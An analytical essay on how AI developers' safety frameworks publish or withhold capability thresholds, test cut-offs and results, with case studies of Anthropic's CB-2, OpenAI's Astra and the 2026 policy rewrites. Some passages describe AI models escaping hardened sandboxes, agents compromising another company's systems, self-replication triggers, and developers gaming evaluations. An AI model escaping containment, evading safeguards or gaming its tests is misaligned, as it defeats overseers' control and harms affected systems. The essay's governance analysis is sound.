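# Public and Private Capability Thresholds in AI Companies' Safety Commitments

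## What a capability threshold is and which parts can be made public

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model has promised to add safeguards, hold back a release or, in the extreme case, stop development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other developers set out such thresholds in public documents generally called safety frameworks. Most thresholds concern severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

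A company that writes a capability threshold also decides how much of it to make public. It might publish a one-sentence description of a weapons capability but not the test for it. It might publish test scores but not the score it would have considered dangerous. People disagree about how much of a threshold should be public, and they often have different parts of it in mind.

### The if-then commitment

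An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model can do X, the company will delay it until safeguards Y are in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, describes the idea. Karnofsky had worked on it in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Part of its appeal was that people who disagreed about when dangerous models would arrive, or whether they would, could sign up to the same text, because it requires little more than testing until a model can do X.

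Karnofsky's worked example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. The notes to the piece roughly define the person as someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a "substantial chance" as anything over 10 percent.

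A company could set limits on things other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared the options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Computing power is easy to measure but a poor proxy for danger, because better algorithms let developers build risky systems with less of it. A limit on estimated risk, meaning the probability of a harm together with its size, would be the most direct. Aviation regulators set such limits using a long record of failures, which AI developers don't have. A company can also start from outcomes it wants to prevent and ask whether its model would uniquely enable them. Capability thresholds became the most common choice because capabilities are more closely related to harm than computing power is and are easier to measure than risk. The Forum left open how a company should decide that a model has crossed a capability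 threshold.

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks with thresholds, and four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, and nine of the twelve documents contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, traces parts of California's, New York's and the European Union's AI laws to these company documents.

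### One threshold in five layers

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns helping people with basic training make known weapons, and the company treats its current top models as having passed it. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. CB-2 is a good example because Anthropic has had to rule on it several times in 2026, and because a reader can divide it into a threat, a wording, a test, a set of results, and a determination with its response.

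Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, publicly describes the threat: a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes creates a new agent whose effects match or exceed those of COVID-19. According to the policy, such teams are held back today because only some hundreds of people in the world have the necessary skill. Anthropic also plans to work out the most worrying specific routes to such a weapon and to share policy recommendations about them with policymakers. The plan names this narrower audience presumably because a detailed list of routes would also interest people who want to build the weapon.

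A model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such a project needs. This wording and its footnotes are public, but they do not specify how often the substitution has to work or how good the resulting design has to be.

Nobody can run the experiment that the threshold's wording implies, because it would end in a weapon. Karnofsky describes a ladder of substitutes. At the top, volunteers attempt laboratory work on a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. Lower down, a human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel, so that researchers learn which steps people most need help with. At the bottom are question-and-answer tests, which are cheap to run and much easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may still be harmless. The result also depends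 on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance, because too little effort can make a capable model look safe.

The public knows roughly what the tests for CB-2 are. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the report a developer issues with a new model) lists red teaming by experts, trials that measure how much the model helps people with biology tasks, and an automated evaluation. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of a later model, notes that the assessment relies mostly on the human exercises. The framework gives no cut-off. In it, Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It stopped specifying tests in advance in October 2024, partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve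 them beforehand.

Anthropic publishes many of its evaluation results. In an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) using Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, thirteen of the sixteen participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time saved suggests that the model helps a great deal, but the feasibility score suggests that it is a bad substitute for an expert. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold but asked for "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

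Readers cannot tell from the numerical results alone whether Anthropic has a private cut-off or no cut-off at all, though the framework's text suggests it has none. The difference matters because a company can only publish a cut-off it has already chosen.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the framework, formally decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company has announced its verdicts on CB-2 along with its doubts about them. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". If either model had crossed, Anthropic planned to extend existing protections to a wider range of biological uses. Those protections include classifiers, which are filters for dangerous material,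 and access controls for trusted users. Customers can already see the response to the lower threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations apply for access to Mythos.

A company can share information with many different audiences without making it fully public. Anthropic's framework provides for several versions of its Risk Report, a periodic report in which Anthropic presents test evidence and explains its decisions.

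| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| The public | A redacted version, with a notice of each redaction |
| All staff with regular clearance | A version with minimal redactions |
| At least 200 employees | The full report |
| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees parts of the company's conduct | The report, the decisions and internal criticism of the report |
| Outside reviewers, when Anthropic engages them | Everything except what the law or the company's legal rights require it to hold back |

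Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were entitled to the full report. Anthropic then restricted access because some material was relevant to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share across a growing workforce. A verdict can therefore be public while part of the reasoning behind it is available to only a few hundred people. The scheme has no separate category for governments, although the companies that made the Seoul commitments had promised to share some information with them.

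### Public, precise and binding

A threshold can be published, clear, or binding on the company, and it can have any of these properties without the others.

Microsoft's framework, which METR excerpts, is public but vague. A model reaches the framework's "high" level for weapons if it gives "a meaningful uplift" to someone with, for example, a science education who wants to make a known weapon. Microsoft does not quantify "meaningful". It chose qualitative thresholds to stay flexible while the science is still developing.

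A company could also do the reverse and keep a precise threshold private. Suppose it used Karnofsky's figures to set a limit in a memo to its board and testers, so that a graduate with $50,000 and six months must not have more than a 10 percent chance of success, but published only a promise to act if a model could "significantly help" such a person. The board could hold the testers to the precise limit, but outsiders could hold the company only to the vaguer promise.

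Publishing a threshold does not by itself bind a company to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations unilaterally. Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, though he granted that readers could easily have thought it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Both the old promise and its replacement were public, so people could see the change.

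Even a precise threshold may be revised. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is among its most exact. One way to cross it is for automation to double the earlier rate of AI progress. According to a footnote, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double the rate brings a gain of about 81-fold. The company reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, conceding that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

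The CB-2 wording also changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant threat actors. Anthropic now reports that its models may give such actors significant uplift without meeting the new test. Anthropic (2026) explains in its change log that the new wording more closely fits the threat it worries about. That may be right, but the new wording excludes a finding that might well have counted as crossing the old threshold.

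Lawmakers have addressed these properties separately. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developer writes the thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories define risk tiers precisely enough to be "measurable".

### The Seoul transparency clause

In the seventh paragraph of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), the companies undertook to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, including how they set thresholds and assess models against them. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share more detailed information that it cannot publish with "trusted actors",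 including its home government, "as appropriate".

This early statement of the problem leaves much to the companies and assigns nobody else to do the weighing. It is also unclear whether the proportionality test applies to both exceptions or only to the commercial one. If it applies only to the commercial one, even a slight increase in risk would justify withholding information. A closing note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but does not specify who should be able to do this.

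Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, tried to apply the clause item by item to what a company knows before it trains a model, including whether it expects the model to approach a threshold. For security, he proposed that the company tell the public whether its protections are good enough to meet its commitments, and tell the government which security level it has reached. He was less definite about commercial secrets. Publishing a model's expected abilities in advance would help governments prepare and let outsiders judge the risks better, but it could also give competitors insight into the model's performance and costs. Belfield concluded that the benefits must be weighed against this drawback, but did not say which is greater.

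The exceptions apply more to some of the five layers than to others. A sentence about substituting for scarce experts gives a weapon-maker no useful information and a competitor very little. Detailed virology test questions might help a weapon-maker, and full results show competitors how good the model is. Neither exception mentions gaming, in which a developer changes what it measures, or how, to avoid a trigger while the danger stays the same. They also don't mention that published test questions can end up in training data by accident, so that a model scores well from memory. Carnegie Endowment notes that test designers often keep their questions and answers off the public web for this reason. The phrase "increase risk" could be stretched to cover both problems.

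The question is which readers should see each layer of a threshold, and whether they should see it before the company tests a model or only afterwards, so that the company responds when a model actually becomes dangerous. For a fair comparison, the public and secret thresholds have to be equally exact and equally binding. If one company's secret threshold is exact and binding while another's public threshold is vague and easily rewritten, any difference in how the companies behave may have nothing to do with secrecy.

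## What companies publish, what they withhold and the reasons they give

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish the wording of their capability thresholds and, in some form, their test results. None of their frameworks includes the score at which the company would treat a model as dangerous, although the developers xAI and Magic have published numerical cut-offs.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP took effect in July 2026, and a company web page last updated on 2 December lists it as current. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), at version 2, is the oldest of the three. After AI agents in one of its tests compromised another company's systems, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further. In September,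 OpenAI was still judging a new model by the wording of version 2.

| Layer | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Public | Public | Public |
| Operational test | Not fixed in advance; reports describe the tests afterwards | Types of test public, with a biological example | Types of test public; the scenarios behind them are not in the framework |
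| Cut-off | None fixed in advance | Set in advance but not stated | Set in advance but not stated |
| Results | Public, with redactions | Public for major releases, sometimes redacted or summarised | Public in safety reports and model cards |
| Stated grounds for withholding | Law, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, possibly others | Intellectual property and safety, as examples | Proprietary and sensitive information |

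Meta's Frontier AI Framework, one of the twelve that METR compared in 2025, does not fit these rows well. Meta started from outcomes and considers whether a model uniquely enables them. That depends on what other tools people already have, so a test score alone could not settle it. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when it chose which capabilities to track, and one of OpenAI's criteria is that people could not already cause the harm with existing tools.

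### The published wording

None of the three companies gives a number for how much help with weapons is too much. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, applies to a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's "High" level requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google DeepMind asks whether a model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift "in reference scenarios" to add expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 it added a "tracked" level below this "critical" level, for attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe". Only OpenAI gives figures for severity, which are thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

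The companies are more specific about the baseline they compare a model with. OpenAI's baseline is a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 and assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year. A fixed date is useful because, if a company compared each model only with the previous one, the danger could grow large through many small increases without any model crossing a threshold. Anthropic conceded that the comparison is "hard to make in practice". Its current wording for CB-1 has no baseline date, though CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, refers to the best AI models of 2023.

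The published definitions of the most severe biological threshold also differ. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace one of the few "world-leading specialists" whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that lets an expert create a highly dangerous new agent, or one that, when connected to laboratory equipment, can produce an already regulated agent from start to finish with no human involved. A model that could run a laboratory unaided, but only to make known agents, would therefore cross OpenAI's Critical level but, going by the wording, might not cross CB-2. Readers could not find a similar gap between two unpublished cut-offs.

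### Cut-offs that exist but are not public

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. For each test, the company chooses an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a level of performance that suggests the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. Staff send the scores to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model. The group weighs all the evidence, so a score alone doesn't determine its conclusion. But whether a model reaches the indicative threshold can affect whether anyone investigates further, and the framework doesn't state that threshold for any test.

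Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to warn that a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company may adjust them if fast progress makes the safety margin too thin. It may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if staff judge that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That could be a sensible correction to a threshold that was set too low. Without published values, outsiders can't tell whether the company is making such a correction or raising the threshold just because its model has reached it.

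OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 illustrates what the public learns when a model crosses a threshold. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra met the threshold. A model can meet it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI published benchmark results and described exercises in which Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. It did not explain how many systems count as "many", or which results would have left Astra at the High level.

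Readers have less reason to worry about the missing cut-off when a company's finding is unfavorable to its own product. The omission would have mattered much more if OpenAI had announced that Astra fell just short.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections. In September it announced the verdict and said it considered the protections good enough for release.

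What companies publish also depends on whether they release a model. OpenAI promises to publish its results for "major deployments". Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it only uses a model internally, it must provide an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that the model adds significantly to the risks from misalignment or automated research. Weapons risks don't trigger this requirement. Excluding them makes some sense because the public can't misuse a model it can't access, but an unreleased model could cross CB-2 without the public learning of it for months.

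### Anthropic's move away from fixed tests

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, came closer to a published cut-off because it relied on tests that the company specified in advance. It also fixed parts of the method, such as using 1 percent of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold, so that the tests would flag a model before it became dangerous. The company reassessed its models at least once for every three months' worth of improvements.

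In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with an "affirmative case", an argument that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. The May 2025 version sets out what Anthropic had to show:

- Staff had mapped the most likely and most serious ways of causing the harm, and had left no substantial risk untested.
- Tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and the results did not come from a fault in the test.
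- Researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw sufficiently useful help from the model, even from a copy without its safety training.
- Staff had made an informal forecast of how far further training and better elicitation would improve the results before the next round.

If the case was not good enough, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

That default made the new approach stricter in one respect, because an affirmative case puts the burden of proof on the company, and doubt counts against the model. Under a fixed threshold, a model that scores below the line passes even if the test was poor. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August 2026, when it tightened its controls on Astra before it was sure.

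In the changelog, Anthropic gives several reasons besides the difficulty of board approval. Fixed tests may miss new risks, or may be triggered well before the danger they are meant to detect. Particular methods became outdated as research advanced, and the science of testing was too immature for Anthropic to determine how large the buffer should be. The three-month timetable had also pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests. Anthropic does not cite secrecy as a reason, and as far as the changelog shows, the public cut-off disappeared because the company stopped setting one.

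The same revision downgraded a trigger for stronger safeguards. Previously, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help would have required them automatically. Anthropic turned this into a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. It explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it worked out the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had first set, called for the stronger safeguards. If that was right, the company would have spent time and money on the old rule for little benefit. But a company trying to escape an inconvenient trigger could give the same explanation.

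SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, criticised the rewrite for giving up measurable commitments. The complaint is fair because anyone who knows the test, the score and the cut-off can check whether a company kept to a fixed trigger, whereas an affirmative case is an argument that outsiders have to judge. Competent readers may disagree about whether a model is "sufficiently far" from danger. Anthropic admits a related problem in its current policy, writing that leaving the method open "creates a challenge" because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

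As a partial substitute, Anthropic committed in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to posting, where possible, descriptions of the test results it believed would show a model was no longer safe to store under its basic standard. It expected to update these posts at least every six to twelve months. Outsiders would have known in advance, at least provisionally, which results to look for, and Anthropic could still have changed its tests. Version 3.4 does not repeat this commitment.

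In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one, saying that thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels. It has since stopped listing the exact controls that future capabilities would need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". The current policy also no longer includes the rule that a model counts as having crossed a threshold if the company can't make a convincing case that it hasn't. Anthropic still does not name in advance the tests that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, though it hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time.

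In return, the public gets longer explanations after the fact. GovAI considers the new Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Although a detailed report can show that a company reasoned carefully about a result, it can't show that the company would have reasoned the same way before it knew the result, as a cut-off fixed in advance would.

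### Detail that would help an attacker

In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic described an unpublished part of its threshold for models that could help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or use weapons. Anthropic was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and instead kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to add stronger protections. It treated the list as sensitive, but planned to keep it updated and share it with organisations such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. The footnote does not confirm that anyone outside Anthropic had received the list.

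Anthropic therefore published only the vague sentence and kept the specific criteria private. There is a good argument for withholding them, because a list of worrying capabilities would presumably name the steps where people trying to build a weapon get stuck and a model could help. Someone planning an attack could use the list to decide what to ask a model, and the company could not take the information back.

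This argument justifies withholding the items on the list, but not much else. Anthropic could have published how many items there were, when it last changed them and whether its newest model had any of the capabilities, all without naming one. Publishing a cut-off is safer still. If a company announced that it would act once graders scored a model's weapon designs at 7 out of 10 for feasibility, a would-be attacker would learn nothing about how to design a weapon. The cut-off might help the attacker work out which models are nearly dangerous, but companies already reveal that in their verdicts. OpenAI, for example, disclosed what Astra could do to well-protected systems before it released the model.

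A company can also describe a test in outline. OpenAI discloses that its biological tests cover five stages, from the initial idea through acquiring materials to release, and include questions about solving laboratory problems, but it does not publish the questions themselves.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, does not mention the list. Readers cannot tell from it alone whether the company abandoned the list, still keeps it, or replaced it with the threat pathways it now plans to describe to policymakers. A company can weaken or drop secret criteria without anyone outside noticing, and people can ask about this list only because Anthropic once mentioned it in public.

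Some details also stay dangerous longer than others. During one test, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI disclosed the finding but did not describe the flaws, which it was still reporting to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers fix them and users update, the details should lose most of their danger. Nobody can patch a route to a new pathogen in the same way, so a company could reasonably keep biological details secret for much longer. Companies have less choice about nuclear weapons, because legal controls prevent anyone from fully studying weapons development outside a classified setting. Partly for this reason, OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risks a research topic in 2025, without formal thresholds.

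### Trade secrets

Anthropic reserves the right to redact trade secrets, technical details of its models and training methods, and "other confidential business information". OpenAI may redact or summarise results to protect intellectual property. If a Google DeepMind model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company will "aim to share relevant information" with government authorities, though concerns about proprietary material may limit what it shares.

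A competitor would gain as little from knowing the cut-off on a weapons test as from knowing the wording of the threshold. Capability scores reveal more, but companies often publish them gladly. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws, and that on a newer version of the test it succeeded far more often than its predecessor while producing far less text. Such figures also serve as advertising. A company that publishes impressive scores will struggle to argue that an awkward score of the same kind is a trade secret.

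The argument is stronger for elicitation. OpenAI tests its models with the best available scaffolds, which are software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Rivals would like to know how to get the same performance, but outsiders need some of the same information to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little testing effort. A company could publish how many hours and how much computing power its testers used, while keeping the software private. This would help readers notice when testers put in too little effort, but not when they designed the test badly.

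Automated AI research is the other difficult area. Google DeepMind may judge those thresholds partly by how much AI has sped up its own work. That evidence is a record of the company's productivity, and a competitor could learn from it which methods work. The results themselves may therefore be valuable secrets, which is rarely true of biology test results.

Belfield left open how to weigh commercial secrets against the public's interest, and in practice each company makes the first judgment itself. Anthropic says its list of grounds for redaction is incomplete. It tries to justify each cut briefly but warns that the justification will often be "very high-level". A reader may therefore learn that a passage was removed for commercial reasons but not whether it contained a training method or an embarrassing result.

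### Tests that go out of date

Astra's perfect score also shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. Once a model gets everything right, the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger one. OpenAI also worried that parts of the test had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. If OpenAI had promised a year earlier to base its decision on a cut-off score in the original test, it would have been bound to a measure it no longer trusted.

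The replacement test relied more on the flaws being recent than on keeping them secret. They were already public, but Astra's training data was less likely to include them. OpenAI could safely publish the number of flaws, the software they affected and the months the test covered. Someone will have to build the test again, because later models may well be trained on material about the same flaws.

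None of this requires a company to hide its cut-offs. Anthropic revised the public text of its policy four times between April and July 2026 and recorded the changes each time. It could do the same with its tests by publishing a dated list of the ones it intends to use for the next model, along with the results that would worry it, and explaining any replacement. Board approval made frequent changes impractical in 2024, but a company can have someone else approve the tests and still name them in advance.

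A drawback of such a record is that people would suspect the company of changing the threshold to suit a model whenever it replaced a test, and sometimes they would be wrong. They can already suspect this, but they have no record to check.

Test questions do have to stay private, but a company can still publish their subject, their number and the cut-off.

None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gives gaming as a reason for withholding information. But a company that expected its staff to train or test models towards a known numerical threshold would have a better reason to keep it secret than any these three have given.

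## How publishing a threshold can make a safety promise credible

A company gives up nothing when it promises to hold back dangerous models. It has to keep the promise later, when a delay might let competitors overtake it. People who hear the promise can foresee this, so even a sincere company may struggle to convince them. A main argument for publishing a capability threshold is that it makes the promise easier to believe.

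The economist Thomas Schelling described the general problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a kidnapper has second thoughts and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet. Both would gain if the kidnapper could rely on this promise, but he can't, because the victim will have no reason to keep it once free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something that the kidnapper could later use for blackmail. The victim then has a reason to keep the promise, so the kidnapper can believe it.

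A company that publishes a threshold puts its reputation at stake, which gives the public limited leverage over it. Similarly, Schelling noted that negotiators sometimes announce their position publicly so that they would lose face by backing down.

### When a company would keep its promise

Suppose a model has crossed a threshold. Let C be the cost of the response the company promised, such as several months' delay. Let L be what the company would lose if people saw it break the promise, including recruits, customers and goodwill from governments. Let p be the chance that someone notices the breach and can prove it. A company that considers only its own interests keeps the promise when

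p × L ≥ C

The table works through this condition with invented numbers. L is 300 in every row.

| Case | p | p × L | C | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague threshold | 0.2 | 60 | 100 | Break the promise |
| Precise public threshold | 0.6 | 180 | 100 | Keep it |
| Precise public threshold, costly response | 0.6 | 180 | 500 | Break it |
| Certain exposure, costly response | 1 | 300 | 500 | Break it |

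In the first two rows, the company keeps its promise once p reaches a third. For p to get that high, the threshold must be both precise and public. The company can always argue that its model didn't reach a vague threshold, and outsiders don't know there is a secret threshold to breach.

When the response costs 500, publishing the threshold is no longer enough to make the company keep its word, because even certain exposure would cost it only 300. With p at 0.6, L would have to be at least 833. Legal penalties could raise L, and a law that also bound competitors would lower C, because the company would fall less far behind them by waiting.

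A company that may rewrite its own policy can also escape its promise by openly changing it. Suppose it would lose 150 in trust by doing so, another invented number. If the loss from responding is 100, the company still does best to keep its promise. If that loss is 500, the company does best to rewrite the policy, because it would lose more by responding or by risking exposure. If the threshold were secret, the company would lose almost nothing by rewriting the policy, so it might do so even when the loss from responding is only 100. Publishing the threshold therefore protects the promise against quiet revision as well as breach, but not when the loss from responding is large enough.

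The condition understates a company's incentive to respond when its staff want the safeguards anyway, because the response then has some value of its own. It also treats C as fixed, but a delay costs a company much more if its competitors keep going. Anthropic's experience with its RSP is relevant to both points.

### The ASL-3 safeguards as a test

Anthropic wanted its first framework, published in 2023, to reassure outsiders and also to act as a "forcing function", a requirement that would make its own staff build safeguards in time. It expected competitors to copy the policy, and hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help companies and governments agree that the danger was real.

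The best evidence on the deadline comes from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against weapons misuse and theft of model weights. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections, but its policy at the time was to apply them when in doubt.

The safeguards were substantial. Classifiers monitored users' questions and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around them. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would then need a long time to copy them out, which would give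 the company a chance to notice.

Anthropic started work on these protections before any model required them. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the preceding model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but that the company expected later models might. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, believes that the company's classifiers would not have become as robust without something like it. Many teams had to cooperate to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure that partners selling the models used the classifiers too. Most people on these teams had other priorities, and the RSP gave the company a shared reason to put this work first.

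A private order from the chief executive might have done some of this. Publicity seems to have helped more with keeping the safeguards in place. Anthropic published a report explaining why the safeguards met its standard, and Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues later considered weakening something, others often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky is an insider who favours such policies, so his account deserves some caution. He was also unsure whether the classifiers had been worth the effort, and worried that the focus on protecting weights had drawn attention away from more ordinary security work.

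Anthropic kept its promise when doing so cost fairly little. It found that it could run the safeguards "at reasonable costs", and it never had to stop selling the model. Because C was low, we can infer little from the episode about what Anthropic would do if C were high.

Anthropic also weakened its commitment on 14 May 2025, when it revised the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, at least explicitly. The company argued that the weapons threat came mainly from many users getting past a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would not much affect it. The argument is reasonable, but the timing was convenient. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated insiders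 at all, and a precise threshold adds little credibility if the response it triggers is unclear.

The precautionary activation also caused some confusion. In the discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wondered how the company distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it treated as if it had. Acting early was safer, but it meant the activation did not clearly show that a model had become dangerous.

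### Whether competitors followed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes AI companies will imitate each other's responsible practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this happens. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. This depends on publicity, because recruits have to know about a practice before it can influence their choice of employer.

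Other companies did adopt frameworks, and GovAI notes that many modelled theirs on the RSP. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the first to follow. Most of the others adopted theirs after the Seoul summit, so political pressure may explain their decisions just as well as imitation does. Amodei's account of the recruits is plausible, but it is an anecdote from someone with an interest in the conclusion.

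Copying a document is also much easier than copying the safeguards it describes. Some companies did introduce classifiers for biological weapons similar to Anthropic's. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026), described the substantive uptake at other companies as "somewhat limited". Karnofsky used to think that companies would compete over the text of their policies, but he now expects a few committed staff to do something good in practice and other companies to match whatever is visible. If he is right, publishing what a company has done may put more pressure on competitors than publishing a threshold.

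Competitors can also copy a company that weakens its commitments. GovAI worried that other companies would cite Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the new reports that Anthropic offered in exchange.

Anthropic says the hoped-for agreement about risk largely failed to develop. Its models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. The company took precautions, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same. Publishing the threshold couldn't fix this, because Anthropic lacked a convincing measurement of the risk.

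### The rewrite of February 2026

In the original RSP of 2023, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, widened this exception. If another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the United States government to act.

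On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept a table of capability thresholds but gave each one both a response that the company planned whatever its competitors did and a more demanding response that it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections but now only recommended security strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model's weights. It also added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it would grade its own progress.

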